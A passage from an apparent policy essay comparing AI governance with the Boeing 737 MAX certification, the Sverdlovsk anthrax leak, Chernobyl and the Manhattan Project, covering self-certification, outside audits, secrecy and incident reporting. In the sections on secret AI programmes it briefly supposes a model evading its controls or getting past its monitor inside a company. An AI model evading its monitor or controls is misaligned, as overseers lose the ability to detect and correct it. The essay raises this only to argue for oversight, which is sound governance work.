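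In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting notes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015 an employee asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing kept the design.

In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed. After a test flight that June, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but added that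 a pilot who fought the software could gradually end up with the plane badly out of balance, as later happened in both crashes.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the redesign. He later said he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. He relied on engineers who did not report to him. This is structural secrecy, whereas the 2013 meeting looks more like a knowing trade-off. But the people who played down MCAS probably did not expect it to crash planes. A well-informed "amoral calculator" would have paid for the simulators, since by January 2020 the crisis had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost fifty times the most it could have owed Southwest.

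### Why the FAA relied on Boeing's employees

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Under the system in force since 2009, a manufacturer maintains a unit of its own employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. Aviation authorities around the world delegate because they have too few staff, aircraft keep getting more complex, and the people who know a design best usually work for the company that made it.

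The FAA was supposed to delegate routine certification work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found the FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS, then handed final approval back to Boeing. The FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had been redesigned, but its certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not, according to Courthouse News. FAA engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the first crash.

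Boeing's delegated employees legally acted on the FAA's behalf but depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure". At least four delegated employees knew about the ten-second test and did not report it to the FAA.

The FAA had received warnings about this arrangement. In 2015 the inspector general found that the agency's oversight often caught paperwork errors rather than serious hazards. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's certification, unions representing FAA staff wrote that trusting a company under financial pressure to judge its own compliance "contradicts human nature".

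The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. One engineer had wanted a steel box around the lithium batteries on the Boeing 787. A former colleague testified that managers left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which decided the box was unnecessary. The FAA grounded the 787 after two battery incidents in January 2013 and later required the box. On the MAX, FAA managers overruled a large group of specialists and a safety review panel who feared that debris from a broken engine could cut the rudder cable.

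These cases are good evidence of bias, but none of them concerned MCAS. Most FAA engineers knew too little about MCAS to object to it. Barkett and colleagues mention the overruled engineers in their account of the crashes, which could wrongly suggest that FAA engineers had objected to the software and been overruled.

The committee's senior Republicans, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, read the inspector general's evidence differently, saying in a statement published by AJOT that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look. An internal FAA review also found no breach of the rules. The Democrats replied, in effect, that a process that approves such a plane is defective. Both views can be true, which makes the case more worrying, because stricter obedience to the existing rules might not have prevented the crashes.

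### The choice to keep flying

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted the plane with a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the next flight MCAS forced the nose down, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the tail control, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but not the use of the cut-off switches, so the next crew did not know about this remedy. On their flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed. The earlier crew had needed a third pilot's help, though Boeing could cite their safe landing as proof that pilots could handle the fault.

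More than 80% of MAX planes lacked a working alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and planned to fix the alert in 2020.

In early November 2018, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots advice that did not mention MCAS by name. The FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. By comparison, US airlines had recently made about 90 million flights over ten years with one passenger death.

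The FAA let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software, with a target date of 12 April 2019. Officials may have reasoned that most of the forecast deaths were decades away and that a few more months of flying would add little risk. They said publicly that they lacked the data to justify a grounding. As at Thiokol, this reversed the burden of proof, because the FAA was waiting for evidence that the plane was dangerous. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told investigators a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the forecast.

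The second crash came 33 days before the target date. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

### Penalties and reforms up to 2026

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. The Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts that Boeing admitted responsibility and prosecutors agreed to defer the case. According to the ruling, prosecutors told the court in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud.

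Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, and the delay helped the company, according to Fortune (2025). After six months of renegotiation, prosecutors dropped both the plea and the charge. In the new agreement, dated 29 May 2025 by the Department of Justice, Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. Fortune reported that Boeing also kept the power to choose who would oversee its compliance.

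O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The appeals court ruled against the victims' families on 31 March 2026. Two weeks later, they asked the full court to review that decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

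Congress kept delegation but tightened it. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency a say in which of their employees act on its behalf. The Senate Commerce Committee found that before the law passed, even while the MAX was being fixed, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production.

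### Where the comparison with AI companies holds

Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies' control over their own safety tests with Boeing's role in certifying the MAX. How a company labels its product can matter as much as the tests. Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system, which avoided the attention that a new function would have attracted. AI executives racing against competitors have a similar incentive to classify a model just below the capability tier that requires stronger safeguards.

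According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also argued to regulators that a version of MCAS had worked well on a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways. An AI company would make the same mistake if it concluded from a model's good record as a chatbot that the model could safely run software on its own.

### Where it fails

The term "self-certification" overstates the oversight of AI companies that test their own models. Boeing's delegated employees applied legal standards on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which could take back the work it had delegated, whereas staff who test an AI model usually apply their employer's own standard, which the employer can change. New AI laws add some duties, but frontier AI has no equivalent of the certificate that an airliner needs before it can carry passengers.

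Aviation also has independent accident investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is separate from the FAA and the industry, and publishes its findings in full. Barkett and colleagues want a similar body for AI, where companies mostly investigate their own incidents.

The 787 investigation shows how much such a body can achieve. In November 2014, after investigating the battery fires for almost two years, the NTSB blamed Boeing's faulty safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight. Boeing was still developing the MAX, and both problems recurred. The NTSB can recommend changes but not order them. A body with the same powers to investigate AI incidents would make failures harder to hide, but others would have to act on its findings.

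The third large difference is that regulators can ground a fleet of aircraft. A developer can shut off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that it has published or that thieves have stolen. Regulators in other countries also put pressure on the FAA by grounding the MAX before it did. That kind of check requires several governments with the authority and information to act independently.

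After crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators grounded the plane and the industry learned from the accidents. The first accident with a much more capable AI system could be far larger, and people might not be able to stop the system afterwards. Checks before release are therefore more important for AI than for aircraft.

### Proposals for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal. It proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify companies' safety claims, because letting companies "check their own homework" has worked poorly in other industries. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including internal deployment and how executives make safety decisions. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, which might gain from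 more demand for audits.

The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more internal material and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the paper acknowledges that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

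This proposal borrows at least as much from accounting as from aviation. Its "auditor of auditors", which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, is modeled on the American body that supervises company auditors. The idea of an independent accident investigator is more clearly borrowed from aviation.

One objection is that outsiders lack the skill or access to check frontier AI. Barkett and colleagues themselves say that expertise accumulates inside the companies, which supports this objection. Brundage and colleagues accept that good auditors are scarce and suggest that several organisations could pool their experts. For access, they propose methods that other industries already use, such as letting a few auditors read sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements.

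The MAX case partly supports each side. Anyone who had read Boeing's internal documents could have found the ten-second test and understood it without rare expertise, so better access would have helped a great deal. But when FAA engineers finally got a full description of MCAS in early 2019, their draft review still called for no corrective action. Auditors also need standards that treat the danger as a failure, and few such standards exist for AI.

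If AI companies pay their auditors, the auditors will have some of the same reasons to stay quiet as Boeing's delegated employees. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs in the industry, and they call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. Barkett and colleagues go further and want evaluators whose funding and access do not depend on the developer, which would probably require a law.

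Kroll and colleagues doubt that audits focused on models reduce risk at all, and count them among the industry's unvalidated rituals. Brundage and colleagues partly share this worry, so they want to audit whole organisations and warn against a "checkbox exercise". The FAA's attention to paperwork errors shows that even a regulator with legal powers can end up just checking boxes.

Their most useful idea for a case like the MAX is that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them change. Under that rule, the March 2016 redesign of MCAS would have cancelled the earlier safety analysis and forced a new one. But the rule would have worked only if someone had told the auditors about the redesign, and Boeing did not tell the FAA officials who approved the manual.

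## Soviet secrecy: the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and Chernobyl

The FAA relied heavily on Boeing, but it was a separate body, and Congress, accident investigators and foreign regulators could examine both. In the Soviet Union, the state developed dangerous technology, operated it and judged whether it was safe. It also controlled the press and hospital records, so few people outside a programme could correct its mistakes. Two accidents happened under this arrangement, the 1979 anthrax leak from a secret weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and the 1986 disaster at the civilian nuclear plant at Chernobyl.

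### The leak at Compound 19

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its own programme for decades, according to Infection Control Today. One site was Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people east of Moscow. On 2 April 1979 anthrax escaped from the compound and the wind carried it south. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system and that staff noticed the mistake soon afterwards. If so, people at the compound probably knew of the danger before anyone fell ill.

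Doctors in Sverdlovsk had to work out from their patients that the disease was anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak but could not establish what caused the release. The first patient it records fell ill on 4 April. Laboratory tests identified anthrax on 11 April, and by then at least 14 people had died. Health officials then quickly gathered patients in one hospital, gave antibiotics to their households and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people eligible. The military took little or no part in this response. More than a third of those who died did not fall ill until after 11 April, so an immediate warning from the compound might have saved some of them.

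Officials blamed meat from infected animals. This was what Turner called a decoy problem, because it drew attention away from the real cause. Posters warned against uninspected meat, and guards at checkpoints seized and burned it. The explanation was plausible because anthrax had been present among the region's livestock since before 1917, and animals south of the city were dying of it. Some local health officials may have believed it themselves.

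### How outsiders found the source

US officials publicly blamed an accident at a military plant, while Soviet and then Russian officials denied it for ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first doubted the American explanation. The National Security Archive reports that he distrusted the intelligence, which was mostly second-hand, and that an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 two Soviet physicians visited the United States and attributed the outbreak's 96 cases and 64 deaths to contaminated meat. Meselson and several of his later co-authors found this plausible but wanted more evidence.

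The team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so they used gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to pay compensation. They documented 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these patients, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. They placed 57 in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five of the 57 lived and regularly worked outside the strip but had attended military reserve classes at a base inside it, starting on 2 April. Another three of the 66 lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to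 50 kilometres from the compound.

Weather records from the city's airport then gave the date. The wind blew along that line for most of 2 April, but did so in fewer than 2% of the airport's reports for the rest of the month. Infected meat would not have made people ill along the path of one day's wind.

Boris Yeltsin was the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and president of Russia by 1992. In May of that year, a Russian newspaper reported him as saying that the KGB had admitted military work caused the outbreak. He gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee later expressed doubt about the claim, so the map is much better evidence than Yeltsin's statement.

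### A shutdown system that could speed up the reactor

The Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, supplied civilian electricity, but the state had divided responsibility for it in much the same closed way. One ministry was responsible for the reactor's design and another for running the plant. The committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the design ministry until 1984, and afterwards it still answered to the authorities that built the plants and generated the power. These details come from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published together with a 1991 report by a Soviet commission.

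Operators control a reactor with rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. Pushing the rods in slows the reaction, and in an emergency they all go in together. In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, most rods carried a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, there was water beneath the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so as the rod began to descend and the graphite pushed the water out, the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Extra steam in the core could also strengthen the reaction, which in turn made more steam. The designers had accepted this partly to get more energy out of the fuel. Both problems were worst when operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods.

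Several warnings preceded the Chernobyl accident. In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant, the first with RBMK reactors, released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, and the people in charge of other RBMK plants did not learn the real cause. But in 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, the design's scientific supervisor, called for an additional, faster shutdown system, and a ministry commission recommended more calculations to check whether the existing one was adequate. Nobody had installed a faster system by 1986.

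In late 1983, engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 measured the effect of the faulty rods. That December the Kurchatov Institute warned that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief design organisation told the plants that it planned to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. It never imposed the limit, and the IAEA's advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

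A rule required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. According to an account of the operators' side in Nuclear Engineering International, they understood the rule as a way to keep power evenly distributed. No RBMK manual mentioned that with too few rods in the core, the shutdown system could increase the reactor's power instead of shutting it down. An operator who broke the rule therefore expected the reactor to become harder to control, but did not expect it to explode.

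The designers' reasons for leaving this out are less clear. The Soviet commission thought the designers knew about the flaw but had never calculated how much damage it could do, and many specialists assumed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant's *Reasons and scale of the accident* is harsher, saying that the designers knew of the reactor's shortcomings and did not inform the staff. The evidence points to both concealment and structural secrecy. Officials gave a misleading account of Leningrad, but the 1984 letter went to the plants, and no independent regulator made anyone act on it.

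### The delayed test

On 25 April 1986 staff at Unit 4 began preparing to test whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down after a loss of outside electricity. They should have completed this test before the unit entered service in December 1983. At 2 p.m. the regional grid controller asked them to wait because, as Kroll and colleagues explain, nearby factories needed the power to meet production quotas. The reactor ran at half power until 11:10 p.m. with its emergency cooling system disconnected, and a late shift carried out the test.

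Shortly after midnight the reactor's power fell almost to zero. Operators raised it by withdrawing control rods but reached only 200 megawatts, when the plan called for 700. They could have stopped there, but they changed the plan on the spot. A calculation after the accident showed that the equivalent of only eight rods remained in the core. The operators probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

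The Chernobyl test began at 1:23 a.m., and 36 seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Nobody has established why. Within three seconds alarms showed power rising rapidly, and six seconds after that the instruments signalled a ruptured fuel channel. The IAEA's advisers thought the control rods were probably decisive in causing the accident.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites two deaths within hours of the Chernobyl explosion and an estimated 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Officials did not begin evacuating Pripyat, a nearby town of almost 50,000 people, until the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion. The Soviet government announced the accident on 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout.

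Chernobyl shows that a state monopoly can create production pressure even without a commercial rival. Demand for electricity delayed the test, and the Soviet commission found that staff incentives favoured production over safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) nevertheless uses the accident as an example of a catastrophe without external pressure.

### Why the first international report blamed the operators

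In August 1986 Soviet scientists led by Valery Legasov told a meeting in Vienna that operators had caused the Chernobyl accident through an extremely improbable combination of rule violations. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) largely accepted this in its first report that September. The group relied on Soviet evidence, found the explanation plausible and did not look for alternatives, although it warned that some details would probably prove wrong. According to Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear professionals abroad also endorsed the emphasis on human error, while stressing how different Western reactors were. The explanation suited them because it implied that their own plants were safe.

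Soviet experts had already blamed the reactor's design. On 1 May, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design was at fault and not the operators. A week later he wrote to the country's leaders. By the end of May, experts at the power ministry had blamed both the design and a violation by the staff. In June Aleksandrov, whose institute had supervised the design, chaired two meetings of a government scientific council that attributed the accident entirely to the staff. Yet within six weeks of the accident officials had announced design changes to RBMK reactors, which would have made little sense if the operators were the only problem.

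Foreign analysts helped expose the flaw once they had some data. When they modeled the power surge on computers, several found that the Soviet explanation could not fully account for it, and they suggested the control rods as an additional cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987.

In its revised report of 1992, INSAG withdrew several accusations against the operators. It acknowledged that no rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, and that the chief engineer had authorised staff to disconnect the emergency cooling. INSAG now emphasised more strongly the reactor's design, the weak regulator and the lack of a "safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. It called the long failure to correct a known flaw "reprehensible".

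The group still criticised the operators for leaving too few control rods in the core and improvising the test. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised 1992 report contained technical errors. The report identifies several deviations from procedure, so Kroll and colleagues overstate the operators' case when they write that investigators found none.

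### What secrecy contributed

Secrecy kept outsiders from correcting safety problems before these accidents and delayed the response afterwards. Chernobyl is the better evidence that outsiders could have helped. Foreign analysts identified the control rod problem from partial data in little more than a year, and INSAG thought an independent safety review would surely have found the design flaws. Sverdlovsk is the better evidence of a delayed response, because doctors lost a week that a warning from Compound 19 could have saved. The compound also could not have invited outside safety inspectors without revealing a banned programme.

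*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same pattern in a study of more than 500 disasters, which found that people had concealed information about the risks. But the study covered only disasters, and some, like *Challenger*, happened in fairly open societies. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japan's nuclear industry, before the 2011 Fukushima accident, practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while complying with formal procedures.

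Secrecy does not always lead to disaster. The US Navy's reactor programme is also military and largely classified, yet it has a long record free of reactor accidents. The Soviet programmes seem to have been so dangerous because they were secret and also had no independent internal checks.

### Secret AI programmes and undisclosed models

A government that built a frontier AI model for military use could easily recreate this arrangement. The same state would develop the model, use it and decide whether it was safe. Officials could keep a failure classified because it was embarrassing, and few people would be able to object.

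Companies are in a partly similar position with unreleased models. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to help build the next ones, with broad permissions and out of regulators' sight. But a company is less able to keep secrets than the Soviet state was, because its employees can resign and speak to journalists, and a court can demand its records. The comparison therefore fits a classified government project better than a private company.

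An AI accident could be easier to hide than either Soviet accident because it might leave less physical evidence. Gravestones and weather records survived at Sverdlovsk, and fallout from Chernobyl crossed a border. If a model evaded its controls inside a company and caused no visible damage, the only evidence might be in logs that the company owns. Other developers most need to hear about near misses like this. Copies of an AI model share its flaws, as RBMK reactors shared theirs, so a fault that one team discovers may matter to everyone who runs the model.

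*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists reasons to be cautious about the comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology, and software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. Private companies lead AI development, it moves quickly, and there is no agreement about its danger like that which followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, shows which policies failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. However, the review included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, so their support for the comparison is unsurprising. The review also does not test whether the recommendations would work.

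Chernobyl is also an imperfect guide to AI because engineers could measure the flaw in the rods and knew several ways to fix it. Nobody can yet measure misalignment that precisely, so outside experts who learned of a problem in an AI model might not know what to do about it.

### The case for keeping some things secret

Complete openness about frontier AI would be dangerous too. A thief who copied a model could run it without the developer's safeguards. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that a leaked system could spread quickly because it is easy to copy. Detailed test results could show criminals which harmful tasks a model does well. Governments also have ordinary military reasons to hide what their systems can do.

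But secrecy has not always worked against determined rivals. One of the works that Hatz reviews found that the physicist Leo Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success in keeping research on nuclear fission secret before the atomic bomb existed. Another, by Toby Ord, notes that Soviet spies penetrated the wartime atomic programme. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. American officials suspected the military laboratory at Sverdlovsk within about a year, while the Soviet government was still telling residents that the cause was meat.

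What a programme hides therefore matters. Knowing about the faulty control rods would have helped every RBMK operator and been of little use to a thief. In AI, it is harder to separate information that improves safety from information that helps an attacker. A description of how a model got past its monitor would help other developers improve their monitors, but it might also help someone trying to defeat them. Such information should probably go only to a limited group of people who can act on it.

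### Arrangements that try to serve both needs

Ortega proposes a way to do this for publicly deployed models. Before release, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if nobody had been hurt. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could investigate and require every relevant company to improve its safeguards.

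The 1983 measurements at Ignalina would have met this definition, because they undermined the claim that the shutdown system always worked. But the proposal does not cover models that a company uses only internally, although Ortega says it could in principle. It also assumes the agency is independent of the developer, which would not be true if the same part of government ran the programme.

Other proposals would check the developer before anything goes wrong. Kierans and colleagues want companies to document their risk decisions in a form that informs outsiders while protecting sensitive details. Honest records would help insurers and courts, but a company could also keep records just for show, the symbolic compliance that Kroll and colleagues warn about. Some proposals in Hatz's review would let private auditors check a company's governance and security under public supervision, and reserve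 the most safety-critical model tests for a public body.

Sharing safety methods is harder between rival countries. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The study found that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets.

The closest working model for overseeing a classified AI programme may be the US Navy's, in which inspectors have security clearances but do not answer to the programme's managers. The programme could also agree in advance what it must tell outsiders after an accident. At Sverdlovsk, officials could have helped the doctors by telling them the name of the disease and the direction of the wind, without describing the laboratory's work. But even that would have exposed a programme the Soviet Union had promised not to have, so a reporting rule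 would have helped only if officials had been willing to admit the programme existed.

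## The Manhattan Project as a government race

Scientists pressed for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 the Americans had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but they kept working at full speed. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

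### The evidence about Germany

The fear was reasonable at first. A German chemist had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German war office had a secret nuclear project by the following spring. Meanwhile, a badly run committee held back the American effort for most of three years. The United States spent $15 million in that period, compared with $1.8 billion in the next three years (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

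Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, was among those who pressed for the change. In June 1942 he warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists were as quick as his own, and the warning helped his case for a bigger American programme. Around the same time, the Germans concluded that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare in wartime, and stopped giving it priority.

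British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that Germany had no large-scale bomb program. It could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the industry a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while any real doubt remained.

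Groves had a point, since a German bomb would have been a catastrophe and spies could have missed the work on it. But intelligence could hardly meet his standard, because failing to find a bomb programme never proves that there isn't one. Anyone who doubted the race had to prove that Germany had no programme, much as the Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay the launch had to prove that the rocket was dangerous.

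Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his wording sooner. In February 1944 he told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was telling some of the same people that the project had been in a serious race early on, which made the German threat a reason for having started the programme rather than for continuing it. That November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed Allied troops into Europe, concluded from documents, laboratories, interviews and tests of river water that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies had seized all the German material and scientists in the spring of 1945. Even after Hitler's defeat, the tempo of the project "continued undiminished", according to *The Early Days of Pugwash* in Physics Today.

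### Why almost nobody left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, once the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Before Rotblat sailed for Britain that Christmas Eve, security officers produced a file accusing him of spying. After he disproved its details, their chief conceded that it was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

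Many of Rotblat's colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the theory worked, and they put off any debate until after the first test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how their work was used. He wrote this forty years later about people who had disagreed with him, so he may have been unfair to them. But curiosity and ambition would keep people working on most programmes, whatever the original reason for starting them.

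### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory formally objected to a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that fear of Germany had been the "compelling reason" for building the bomb so fast. They proposed demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. Without an agreement, they expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the bomb's first appearance, and they thought other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

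Accounts differ on whether Stimson saw the report. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016), he responded by asking a panel of four senior scientists for their view. The Nuclear Museum is unsure he ever saw it, and says one of his aides falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town. Compton, who sat on the panel, had attached a note to the report complaining that it ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. In its reply, *Scientific Panel, June 16, 1945* (1945), the panel wrote that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the committee advising on the bomb agreed five days later and favoured using it as soon as possible and without warning.

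Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to start the programme, then tried to reach President Truman. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers argued that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on America. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

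Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, including his own office. Groves did not send it to Stimson until August, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Military authorities had already stopped people from circulating it at Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. Many workers could not have signed anyway, because secrecy rules kept them from knowing they were building a bomb.

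This was structural secrecy combined with deliberate obstruction, but better channels might not have changed the outcome. The scientific panel considered a demonstration and rejected it on the merits. The United States was still fighting Japan, so officials had another purpose for the project when the original one disappeared. They had also spent a great deal of money, and Franck's group expected some people to argue that taxpayers would want a return on it. The dissenters also did not ask the government to close the programme. Franck's group assumed that production would continue, and Szilard accepted in his petition that the country might eventually have to use the bomb.

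The more serious failure came earlier, in that the programme's leaders do not seem to have agreed what evidence about Germany would make them reconsider the programme. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, had even told President Roosevelt in 1943 that its emphasis would shift if the target was Japan. The purpose changed gradually from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, so people like Rotblat had no obvious moment to object.

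### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The project's scientists did take one safety question seriously. In the summer of 1942 Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could start a reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer brought the question to Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

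In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan interviewed Hans Bethe, the physicist who first checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Bethe had found it "incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer quickly accepted his reasoning. Physicist Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos, and Bethe regarded the matter as closed well before the first test in July 1945. Compton had not seen these calculations. In 1959 an interviewer quoted him as putting the odds at slightly less than one in three million, but Bethe replied that she had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance whatever. A 1946 analysis by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin was a little more cautious. It found no reason to expect a spreading reaction but called further work "highly desirable". In 1979 two physicists at another American weapons laboratory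 ruled out such a reaction in both the air and the oceans.

In some ways this was a good safety review. A staff member raised the worry, his superiors listened, and a leading expert tried to answer it. Ord criticises the conditions they worked in. Wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, the scientists wanted the bomb to succeed, and a handful of people decided for everyone on Earth that they had checked thoroughly enough. He suggests that a red team should have argued for stopping and that a second group should have analysed the problem separately.

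A tiny calculated risk is only as trustworthy as the calculation. Suppose that scientists put a risk at one in three million, but that there is a 1% chance they have made a serious mistake, in which case the real risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then

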